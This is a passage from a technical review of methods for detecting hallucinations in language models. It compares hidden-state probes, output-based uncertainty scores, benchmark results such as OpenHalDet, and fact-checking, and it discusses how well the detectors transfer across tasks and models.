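SAPLMA needs someone to label statements as true or false. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed that requirement by training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more answers and computed the entropy of their meanings. They then split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that kept the values within each group as close together as possible, and trained the probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no extra answers.

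Kossen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy should be easier to find in hidden states than truth, because entropy is a property of the model, whereas truth depends on outside facts. They report that their probes generalized better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness, but did not match sampling methods that use about ten times as much computation. Like semantic entropy itself, the probes miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

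Both of these detectors work on short statements or answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) wanted a detector that could mark errors in long answers as the model writes them. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text, whereas a claim may only become checkable at the end of its sentence.

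To get labels, Obeso and colleagues gave several models thousands of prompts that call for detailed answers about people, scientific topics, court cases and literature references. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. In a check on 50 entities, a human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels. They also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of these errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

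The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model and scores every token. Training gradually shifts its weight from individual tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity. An invented name then needs only one high token, while a genuine name needs all its tokens to be low. A stronger version also trains small adapters, extra weights that slightly alter the language model itself. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where the semantic entropy baseline for long text is an adapted version:

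| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead over semantic entropy is largest on long text. Part of this lead may come from the labels, because the same system labelled the training answers and the LongFact test answers. A probe can learn that system's labelling habits, including its mistakes, whereas semantic entropy can't because it involves no training. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe was no better than semantic entropy on MATH, and it scored 0.92 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.94 for simple token entropy.

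Obeso and colleagues don't consider the detector ready for use. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of genuine entities, the best version finds about 70% of the invented ones in long text. They also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The method also isn't designed to catch sentences that connect two real entities wrongly, such as one that credits a real book to a real author who didn't write it.

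### A single direction

SAPLMA used a neural network, whereas Obeso and colleagues got good results from a weighted sum. Many other designs are more elaborate than either. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ICR Probe* that looking at one layer misses how hidden states change from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues asked whether the signal is complicated enough to need such designs. They used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which read right and wrong answers from three datasets instead of writing their own.

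Their central quantity is the mean shift:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average hidden state for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the average for factual ones. They compared how well a classifier does with different parts of the hidden state, averaging over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| What the classifier receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
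| Full hidden state, no penalty on weights | 0.928 |
| Full hidden state, strong penalty on weights | 0.952 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal. The first row is good evidence that one direction out of about 4,000 carries a great deal of it. That direction alone achieves 78% of the unpenalised probe's improvement over random guessing (0.5) and 74% of the penalised probe's.

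The more dramatic-looking result in the last row follows almost entirely from the mathematics of linear classifiers. Removing δ makes the two class averages identical in whatever is left. At zero weights, the slope of a linear probe's training error is proportional to the difference between those averages, so the slope is zero too. Because the error curve has a single valley, zero weights are then the best fit. The same collapse would occur in any dataset, however its signal was arranged.

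The removal test doesn't show that the other directions are useless. In a hidden state of two numbers, the first could be the signal (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise) plus a large random disturbance, and the second could be the disturbance alone. The class averages would differ only in the first number, so δ would point along it. The first number separates the classes poorly by itself, but subtracting the second from it separates them perfectly. Deleting the first number leaves only noise. The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 appears to come mostly from cancelling shared noise in this way. A classifier that starts from δ and corrects for correlations between the hidden state's numbers reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap.

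The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, because Lee and colleagues removed it from the classifier's data without changing the model. To test this, they ran a separate pilot in which they pushed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B along δ while it chose between answers. Pushing away from the hallucinated side improved its choices and pushing towards it worsened them, with a total swing of 5.8 percentage points. Pushing along ten random directions had no systematic effect. This is more direct evidence of a causal role, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

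A small neural network came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations. Lee and colleagues also built 12 more complex alternatives, and none beat the linear probe's score of 0.952. Eleven scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and the twelfth has no comparable score because it only works between datasets. They built these alternatives to test particular ideas about geometry, so the result is weaker evidence for the linear probe than beating 12 published detectors would be.

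Mrykhin and Malykh found that one form of added complexity does help. Their prompt embedding probe keeps the weighted sum but inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, which changes the hidden state that the probe reads. It beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. The ordinary probe may have done worse because the penalty on its weights was much weaker than the one Lee and colleagues recommend. But a stronger penalty added only about 0.02 in a similar comparison by Lee and colleagues, so the weak penalty probably doesn't explain a gain of 0.11. It may matter more that Mrykhin and Malykh, unlike Lee and colleagues, tested answers that the models had generated themselves.

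Lee and colleagues also tested their direction, which they had found using ready-made answers, on 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and was almost at right angles to the direction that separated right from wrong generated answers. Their result on ready-made answers describes how models represent right and wrong text that they read, but it doesn't establish that the same simple structure exists when a model makes its own mistakes, which a deployed detector has to catch.

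### Geometry and gradients

Some white-box scores need no trained classifier. EigenScore, which Chao Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* (2024), applies the logic of semantic entropy to hidden states. The model answers the same question K times, and each answer supplies one vector from a middle layer. The score measures how widely the vectors spread:

EigenScore = (1/K) × [ln λ₁ + … + ln λ_K]

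where λ₁ to λ_K are the eigenvalues of the answers' covariance matrix, after the addition of a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Each eigenvalue gives the amount of spread in one direction. If the answers mean the same thing, their vectors nearly coincide, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low. No entailment model has to group the answers, but EigenScore gives up the advantage of a single generation.

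Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, look for spread within one text. They place the hidden states of all its tokens side by side in a matrix and compute the singular values, which measure how strongly the vectors extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The D-Score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the strongest:

D = number of singular values σᵢ for which σ₁ / σᵢ ≤ τ

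where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a chosen tolerance. With singular values of 100, 40, 25, 8 and 3 and a tolerance of 5, the D-Score is 3.

Raimondi and colleagues reason that a well-supported text should produce hidden states that vary along a few main directions. If the text conflicts with something the model has learned, the hidden states may have to carry both the assertion and traces of the contrary evidence, which adds directions. They prove that the count of main directions rises if the added ones are strong enough and perpendicular to the existing ones. They can't prove that hallucinations add such directions, and they acknowledge that a complex but accurate text may also score high. Length may also confound the score, since the count can't exceed the number of tokens. They report better results than competing methods on two datasets and three open models. Even this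 score needs some labelled answers, because users have to choose the layer, tolerance and threshold.

Grad Detect, a detector by Kamat and colleagues, uses gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. It attaches a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", to the user's question and computes the gradient for that reply at every layer. It then compares these gradients with average gradients from questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small network turns the similarities into a prediction. Across 11 models and four question sets, AUROCs for telling correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, and the detector predicted with 94% to 99% accuracy whether the model would answer at all.

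Grad Detect computes these gradients without using the model's own answer, so two different answers to the same question would get the same score. The score estimates whether the model is likely to get the question right. That may be enough to decide when to send a question elsewhere, but it can't show whether a particular answer is wrong or where the error is.

### Whether a white-box score can be readable

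The D-Score comes closest to having a unit that a reader can state. A score of 3 means that three directions have at least a fifth of the strength of the strongest one. Anyone with the weights and the recorded text can run the model again and get the same count. But a direction in a hidden state has no everyday meaning, so the reader learns how the score works but not what a 3 means for the text. EigenScore has the same problem, and its logarithm makes it even harder to interpret.

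A linear probe's output breaks down exactly into one term per number in the hidden state, much as the ensemble score in the previous section breaks down into three named parts. But a reviewer learns nothing from being told that "number 2,117 contributed 0.04." The influential numbers are also unstable. When Lee and colleagues refitted a sparse probe on five different portions of the data, only four of the top 20 numbers appeared every time.

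Semantic entropy probes offer a better route because they predict something observable. A score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that ten sampled answers would show high semantic entropy. A reviewer who doubts the score can sample ten answers and measure their entropy, even though the probe's internal computation remains opaque. For the probes of Obeso and colleagues, the useful output is the location of the warning. A reviewer who sees a highlighted date knows to look it up, whatever the exact score.

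### Truth, uncertainty or familiarity

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. It might be whether the model represents the statement as true, how unsure the model is, or how familiar the topic and wording are from training. These signals usually agree because models tend to be right and certain about familiar things. But when a model confidently repeats a popular misconception, a probe that detects truth could flag the error, while one that detects uncertainty or unfamiliarity would miss it.

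SAPLMA's result on a held-out topic is evidence that the probe detects truth, because a probe that had only learned which topics were difficult would have little basis for judging a new one. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) review later work in which linear classifiers also separated true from false statements, and they regard the evidence for an internal representation of truth as compelling. The MATH result is also evidence for this, because the probes of Obeso and colleagues were trained only on entities such as names and dates, yet detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems, where an unfamiliar name can't be the clue. Those probes may still have been detecting uncertainty, since semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty, also did fairly well on those problems.

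Negation is a problem for the view that these probes detect truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA only on affirmative statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that it fails on negated ones. A probe that detects association would fail this way, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both link two things that belong together, though only the first is true. Bürger and colleagues respond that truth occupies two dimensions of the hidden states instead of one, so a probe has to separate truth from the grammatical form of the statement. On this view, SAPLMA failed because its training data was too narrow, and a better probe can still find truth.

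*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) challenges that defence. The researchers altered the form of true and false statements, used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the new versions were to the model, and tested probes on them. They conclude that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Cheang, Chan and colleagues make a similar claim in the subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If a model has thoroughly absorbed a false association, recalling it may look the same in its internal states as recalling a fact.

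The case that detectors read the model's uncertainty rests on probes that work before the model writes an answer. Kossen and colleagues found that the hidden state at the end of a question predicts how much the model's answers will vary. In eight of nine combinations, Mrykhin and Malykh's probe, which reads the hidden state at that same point, beat an ordinary probe that had access to the finished answer. Since a probe can't detect whether an unwritten answer is true, it must be detecting something about the question, such as how much the model has learned about the subject. Grad Detect's success with fixed replies supports this interpretation.

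Uncertainty about the question can't be the full explanation, however. Lee and colleagues compared right and wrong answers in the same context, so a probe that used only the context would have had an AUROC of about 0.5. Theirs had an AUROC of 0.952, so it must have responded to the answer, though it is less clear which feature of the answer mattered. Length explains little, as it had an AUROC of at most 0.61 on its own, but wrong answers written for a benchmark may differ from right ones in style. Lee and colleagues concede that only tests on freely generated text could rule this out, and the direction failed on such text in their pilot.

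Their directions also differed sharply between datasets. Two halves of TruthfulQA, the set about misconceptions, gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the average similarity between different datasets was only 0.12. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces. The datasets also define error differently. TruthfulQA's labels mark whether an answer is true, while those of FaithDial, another of the three, mark whether a reply is faithful to a supplied text, so a single truth direction across all three would be surprising.

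Labeling also complicates the results of Obeso and colleagues, who counted entities with insufficient evidence as hallucinations. A real but obscure person could therefore get the same label as an invented one, and a probe trained on those labels may learn to detect obscurity as well as falsehood. The probes did nearly as well on text from other models as on their own model's text, so they can't depend entirely on the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. They may instead reflect how plausible the text is to the model that reads it.

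Present evidence suggests that a probe that reads only the question is best understood as a detector of uncertainty or unfamiliarity. A probe that reads the answer seems to detect something more, but nobody has cleanly separated truth from plausibility and style. Even an ideal probe would be limited, because if the model has learned only a misconception, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. Raimondi and colleagues account for this limit by defining an internal hallucination as an unsupported claim that also looks unlikely given the model's internal information.

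## Which kind of detector catches more errors

Most comparisons of detectors come from researchers who are introducing their own detector and chose the models, questions and competing detectors. Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet to compare detectors on equal terms. A language model answers each question once and then samples five more answers. The benchmark stores the texts, token probabilities and hidden states. All 16 detectors score the same stored answers and are evaluated against the same labels. Each detector receives only the data its type of access allows.

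Eight of the 17 datasets cover question answering. The other nine cover answers based on retrieved documents, summarisation, mathematics, science, programming, tool use and multilingual reading. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer by comparing it with reference answers and, where a dataset lists them, with known wrong ones. It labels programs the same way, although running them would be a more reliable test.

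### Results by family and by task

Li and colleagues ran the full benchmark on four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all the datasets. "Output-based" covers black-box and gray-box detectors together.

| Model | Black-box average | Gray-box average | White-box average | Best output-based detector | Best white-box detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
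| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

White-box and output-based detectors have similar average scores, especially on the smallest model. But an average is the score to expect from a detector picked at random, and white-box detectors vary widely. On Llama-3.2-3B, their scores range from 0.57 for CCS, which searches hidden states for a direction that gives consistent verdicts on contrasting statements, to 0.75 for MIND, a small neural network that reads the model's final layer. The best white-box detector beats the best output-based one by 0.04 to 0.06 on every model. Picking the best detectors after seeing the results inflates both scores about equally, since there were eight white-box detectors and nine output-based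 ones.

The size of the lead depends on the task. These are the best AUROCs in each family for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Summarisation | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Science | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Programming | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
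| Tool use | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, scored 0.81 on question answering, compared with 0.74 for SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model. It scored 0.93 on tool use, where the model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments, but 0.68 on multilingual reading, well below the best black-box score. The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT was the best detector for summaries, scoring 0.70 against 0.62 for the best white-box detector, and a gray-box score was best for multilingual reading.

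Every family of detectors does poorly on some tasks. No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries for any of the four models, or on programming for either Qwen model. The labels may partly explain the low scores on summaries. The judge compares each summary with a reference summary, so it may mark down a faithful one that includes other facts from the article.

Many of the individual results are also noisy. HumanEval, one of the two programming sets, has 164 problems, and only a fifth of each dataset is used for testing. With about 33 test answers, chance can move an AUROC by 0.1. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, every reported AUROC is a multiple of 1/128 to within rounding. Comparing 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer would produce this pattern, and eight answers of each kind are enough to form 64 pairs. Detectors' scores on that set range from 0.52 to 0.97, and all of them are included in the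 averages. Rankings on a single dataset are therefore unreliable, though a lead that recurs across four models and many datasets deserves some trust.

### Access and labelled examples

The leading white-box detectors had the advantage of labelled training data as well as access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fitted SAPLMA, MIND and other probes on labelled answers from the training part. These probes therefore learned from hundreds or thousands of graded answers to the same type of question as the test questions, while SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and perplexity used no labels.

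OpenHalDet trains even MIND and semantic entropy probes on answers labelled as correct or hallucinated, although both were designed to work without such labels. The original MIND created its training labels automatically, and Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict semantic entropy. The benchmark's results for "semantic entropy probes" are therefore results for an ordinary correctness probe.

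Two of the weaker detectors help separate the effect of access to hidden states from the effect of labels. EigenScore reads hidden states but uses no labels. Its overall AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.65, and it did not beat lexical similarity, a black-box score that only measures how much wording the sampled answers share, on any of the four models. ICR Probe uses both hidden states and labels but scored only 0.59 to 0.61, so labels don't make up for poorly chosen internal features. The detectors that did well combined suitable hidden states with labelled examples from the same dataset.

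SAPLMA's results can vary widely between benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, its AUROC is 0.92 in OpenHalDet but 0.60 in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025). SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model also dropped, from 0.92 to 0.75, so differences in prompts and labels probably explain part of SAPLMA's drop. We would expect SAPLMA to drop further if its probe had been trained on examples that matched the test data less closely.

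Measuring what hidden states contribute would require training a classifier on output scores with the same labels that the probes received. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* does half of that experiment by training a classifier to combine a range of output scores for each answer. One version was logistic regression, which has the same formula as a linear probe but takes a few readable scores as inputs instead of thousands of hidden-state numbers. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten sampled answers per question and nine datasets of short answers, long answers and code. The paper checked the code by running it against test cases.

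The best trained ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Simple classifiers often reached their full performance with 100 to 200 labelled answers. The ensembles were also well calibrated, with an average gap of at most 0.06 between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The best single score was chosen using the test results, which makes it a demanding baseline, but the best of the four ensemble methods seems to have been chosen the same way.

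The gains are modest, averaging 0.03 AUROC over the 20 combinations with short answers. If labels improved the output scores in OpenHalDet by the same amount, they would close at least half of the best probes' 0.04 to 0.06 lead. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies share no models and few datasets, but it suggests that a good part of the probes' advantage comes from training rather than from access to the model's internals.

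The paper also concludes that ensembles of text-only scores are nearly as effective as full ensembles. It supports this with the finding that a text-only ensemble beat the best text-only score in 19 of 20 cases, which does not compare the two kinds of ensemble. Full ensembles led text-only ones by 0.03 on average, as much as the whole gain from using an ensemble. The gap was much larger on a set of mathematics problems with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the full ensemble scored 0.90 and the text-only one 0.79. Text-only ensembles still beat the best single score of any kind in half of the 20 cases, so a customer who receives only text can make up for much of the missing information by grading some answers.

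None of these ensembles used hidden states. The paper's "white-box" ensembles are classifiers that combine token probabilities from a single answer. It reports that they offer limited benefit, as they beat their best component in only 11 of 20 cases. The usefulness of token probabilities varied greatly between providers. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the best score based on them reached 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper leaves open whether a similar ensemble of internal signals would do better.

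### Errors that the model repeats with confidence

A detector's average performance over all errors doesn't show which errors it misses. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats the answer when asked again and whether it gives the answer's tokens high probability. The scheme is named after the four resulting combinations.

| | Sampled answers differ | Sampled answers agree |
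|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement scores can catch it | Entrenched: neither type of score can catch it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both types can catch it | Knotted: token-probability scores can catch it |

Entrenched errors are the serious problem for readable scores, which can't distinguish a misconception the model repeats confidently from a well-known fact. A second model acting as a judge could catch such an error, but only if it hasn't learned the same misconception.

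Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In PopQA, a set of questions about named entities, those about obscure entities fell most often into the confabulation group and those about popular entities fell into the entrenched group, as he had predicted. The second result is weak support for the scheme, because the counts include correct answers, which are also naturally consistent and confident.

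His hardest test used 500 questions from SelfAware that have no answer. The models confidently fabricated answers to about 90% of them. He tested how well 15 output-based scores, including judgements by other models, separated these fabrications from the appropriate replies. The best AUROC for any model was 0.59, and 13 of the 15 scores did worse than guessing on GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 0.68 on ordinary trivia.

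Chauhan attributes this failure to the fabrications being confident and repeatable, which leaves the scores nothing to measure. For Llama-3-8B, 62% of the answers did fall into the entrenched group. The evidence is much weaker for the two larger models. He measured their agreement by the share of identical answers, which was zero every time, so all the answers fell on the same side of the threshold. Their placement in the "agree" column therefore doesn't show that these models repeated themselves. This problem doesn't affect the low AUROCs, although they are based on only 36 to 60 appropriate replies per model.

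Hidden states were slightly more informative. Chauhan trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's correct and incorrect trivia answers and applied them to the unanswerable questions. The last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.43, no better than chance. The layer 8 probe reached 0.63, the only result among the four layers that survived a correction for multiple tests. The hidden states therefore seem to hold some information that the output lacks here, but too little for a useful detector.

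OpenHalDet provides stronger evidence that probes help with repeated errors. On TriviaQA, the best output score and the best probe for Llama-3.1-8B both reached 0.92. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the best probe scored 0.77, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy and 0.67 for SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model. The gap was wider for Qwen3-8B, at 0.86 for the best probe and 0.67 for the best output score. We would expect this if the probes' advantage lies mainly in confident errors. However, the probes were trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so they could have learned which topics attract misconceptions without detecting that a particular answer is false.

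### Error that the model's probabilities cannot reveal

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that part of a model's error is invisible in its own probabilities for mathematical reasons. He compares the model with an "oracle", a stronger language model that reads the same text. For each candidate next token x, their disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the oracle's. The average squared disagreement, with tokens weighted by p_M, splits into two parts:

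E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second risk. The bias, E[δ], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the average surprise of the model's outputs under the oracle's probabilities, minus the model's entropy. The risk, Var[δ], depends on the oracle's probability for every candidate, which the model doesn't have.

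Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. If the oracle gives them the same probabilities, δ is zero for both tokens and the risk is zero. If the oracle gives them 0.9 and 0.1, δ is −0.59 for the first and 1.61 for the second, and the risk is 1.21. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, with an entropy of one bit, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

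The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. The bias also changes between the two cases, from 0 to 0.51, so it can't be computed without the oracle either. The same holds for any error measured against an outside standard. A detector can work without computing the error exactly, as long as its scores are higher, on average, when the error is larger, and experiments can test whether they are. The argument also counts disagreement with the oracle as error, although the oracle is a stronger model that can be wrong too.

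Chakrabarti ran experiments, mostly on Qwen3 models. At the first unsupported claim in a long answer, entropy and risk rose together. Entropy then halved within one token, while risk took three to five tokens to halve. An unsupported claim also made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor that grew from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the model with 8 billion parameters. After stating an invented fact, a model can continue fluently and with high confidence, so scores based on uncertainty may miss these later errors.

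In his direct test of a detector, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that immediately followed another than on first fabrications. The later fabrications were nearly four times as numerous. The warning signal is therefore weaker on later fabrications, but it could still separate true claims from false ones if semantic entropy is also lower on true claims at the same points in the answer. The comparison doesn't include an AUROC for the later claims, which would settle this.

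In another experiment, Chakrabarti adjusted the model's token probabilities during generation to reduce the risk while holding the bias fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models, which is good evidence that the risk contributes to later errors. But the adjustment uses the oracle's probabilities at every step, so the experiment does not show how much of the risk a detector could infer from the model alone.

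Strictly, the argument also applies to hidden-state probes, because hidden states don't contain the oracle's probabilities either. It doesn't rule out probes in practice, though, because training labels add outside information, and a probe can learn which internal patterns tend to accompany errors. A classifier trained on token probabilities can do the same. The detector test used only semantic entropy, so it doesn't show whether probes also weaken after the first fabrication.

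The paper's title also needs a qualification. Larger models deteriorated more in relative terms over the course of an answer, but they started with far fewer errors. On a benchmark of long factual answers, 63% of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start, compared with 11% of the largest model's. Relative increases of 14% and 153% bring those figures to about 72% and 28% by the end, so the largest model was still much more accurate.

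### Comparing detectors with fact-checking

Checking answers against outside evidence is the obvious way to catch errors that a model repeats with confidence. Su and colleagues compared 13 hallucination detectors, most of them output-based, with four fact-checking methods on the same answers. They put 500 questions from each of six sets to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each fact-checker searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and used a language model or a smaller trained classifier to judge the answer against them. A separate model labeled the answers using the reference answers and supporting documents, and human reviewers agreed with at least 97% of its labels.

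Neither approach was better overall. The best hallucination detector beat the best fact-checker on four of the six question sets for Llama and on three for Qwen. Fact-checking did respectably, given that its best method was chosen from only four candidates and the best detector from 13. Trained probes on hidden states were the best detectors in only two of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the other ten, a score based on samples, probabilities or another form of uncertainty did better.

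The two approaches often failed on different answers. When a method of one kind misjudged an answer, a method of the other kind got it right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind. Two independent methods that were each right 63% of the time would also reach 63%, so the errors of the two approaches may overlap little. Combining their scores helped as a result. In ten of the twelve cases, at least one of the five combinations that Su and colleagues tried beat every individual method.

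The two kinds of detector make errors for different reasons. In one example, a language model was asked who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch film and correctly named Taylor Momsen. When the search used only the question, it returned no passage about her, and the fact-checker flagged the right answer as a hallucination. Adding the answer to the search terms turned up the right passage and corrected the verdict. Hallucination detectors don't depend on a search, but they raised false alarms when the model expressed the same correct answer in several ways. When a model is confidently wrong, fact-checking has a clear advantage if the search finds the right evidence, because that evidence doesn't come from the model.

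### From small open models to frontier systems

Most tests of hidden-state detectors use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The closed models in the output-score studies, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are much more capable but no longer current. The trend in results as models improve is therefore the best available evidence of how either kind of detector would perform on the strongest systems.

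Li and colleagues repeated their tests on seven of their datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. The average AUROC of each SelfCheckGPT variant was about 0.06 lower than with Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets. The average for the four strongest probes fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. Stated confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.71, which put it above both SelfCheckGPT variants. The two models also differ in version, so size may not be the only cause.

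Chauhan's results suggest a similar pattern for trivia. On TriviaQA, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On PopQA, however, the best agreement score had a higher AUROC for both larger models than for Llama. Both results may arise because a stronger model has learned most of the common facts, so its remaining errors about them tend to be confident misconceptions, while it still has to guess about obscure subjects.

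On this evidence, readable scores are probably also weak at catching confident errors in frontier systems, and this weakness may matter more as simple guesses become rarer. It is much less certain that probes would keep their numerical lead. None of these studies tested hidden states in a leading closed model, and most of their datasets contain single-turn questions with short answers, whereas current systems often reason at length and use search tools before they reply.

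Anyone choosing a detector for such a system will have to test it on graded answers from that system. The 100 to 200 answers that are enough to train a simple ensemble are too few to rank detectors reliably. If 20 of 200 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than the best probes' lead over the best output scores in OpenHalDet.

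## Whether a detector still works on new data and new models

A test on graded answers shows how a detector performs with one model and one kind of question. After deployment, users may ask about other subjects, the operator may add a task, or the provider may replace the model. Any of these changes can make the detector less accurate, but they affect different parts of it.

### What changes and what needs refitting

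In transfer to new questions, the same model does the same task on different material, such as science questions instead of general trivia. Transfer to a new task changes what the model has to do, and often what counts as a hallucination. For example, a detector trained to detect false trivia answers might have to judge summaries, where anything the source article doesn't support is an error. In transfer to a new model, or a new version of the same one, the probabilities and hidden states that the detector uses come from a different model.

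| Part of the detector | New questions | New task or definition | New model or version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | Keep, but test | Refit, preferably on several tasks | Refit |
| Layer and token | Keep | Choose again | Choose again |
| Threshold | Check whether the error rate has changed | Reset | Reset |
| Entailment model | Keep if it handles the subject | Test, and replace if necessary | Usually keep |

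Probe weights depend most closely on the model, because a given number in one model's hidden state has no counterpart in another's. The risk is less obvious with a new version of the same model, because its hidden states usually have the same length. The old probe still produces scores, and nothing warns the operator that they may be wrong. The precision at which the software stores numbers also matters. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report that AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally fitted a probe at one precision and ran it at another.

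### Truth signals that differ between tasks

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their linear probes read the hidden state at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well when training and test questions came from the same dataset. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best output-based score.

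Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the lowest output value among the answer's tokens, a simple score that needs no training. They did so mostly when the two datasets called on similar skills, such as answering factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill, rather than a universal one.

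Two features of the test favoured the probes, which makes this negative result more convincing. The researchers used labels from each target dataset to choose the best layer and token, but a builder wouldn't have those labels for new data. They also counted reversed rankings as successes, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, even though a reversed detector would mostly flag correct answers in use.

Later results are more favourable. Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, because choosing it on the target data would defeat the purpose of the test. They trained their detector on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. These four datasets may resemble each other more than the ten that Orgad and colleagues used. The figures also don't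 show whether the detector transferred better than token probabilities would have.

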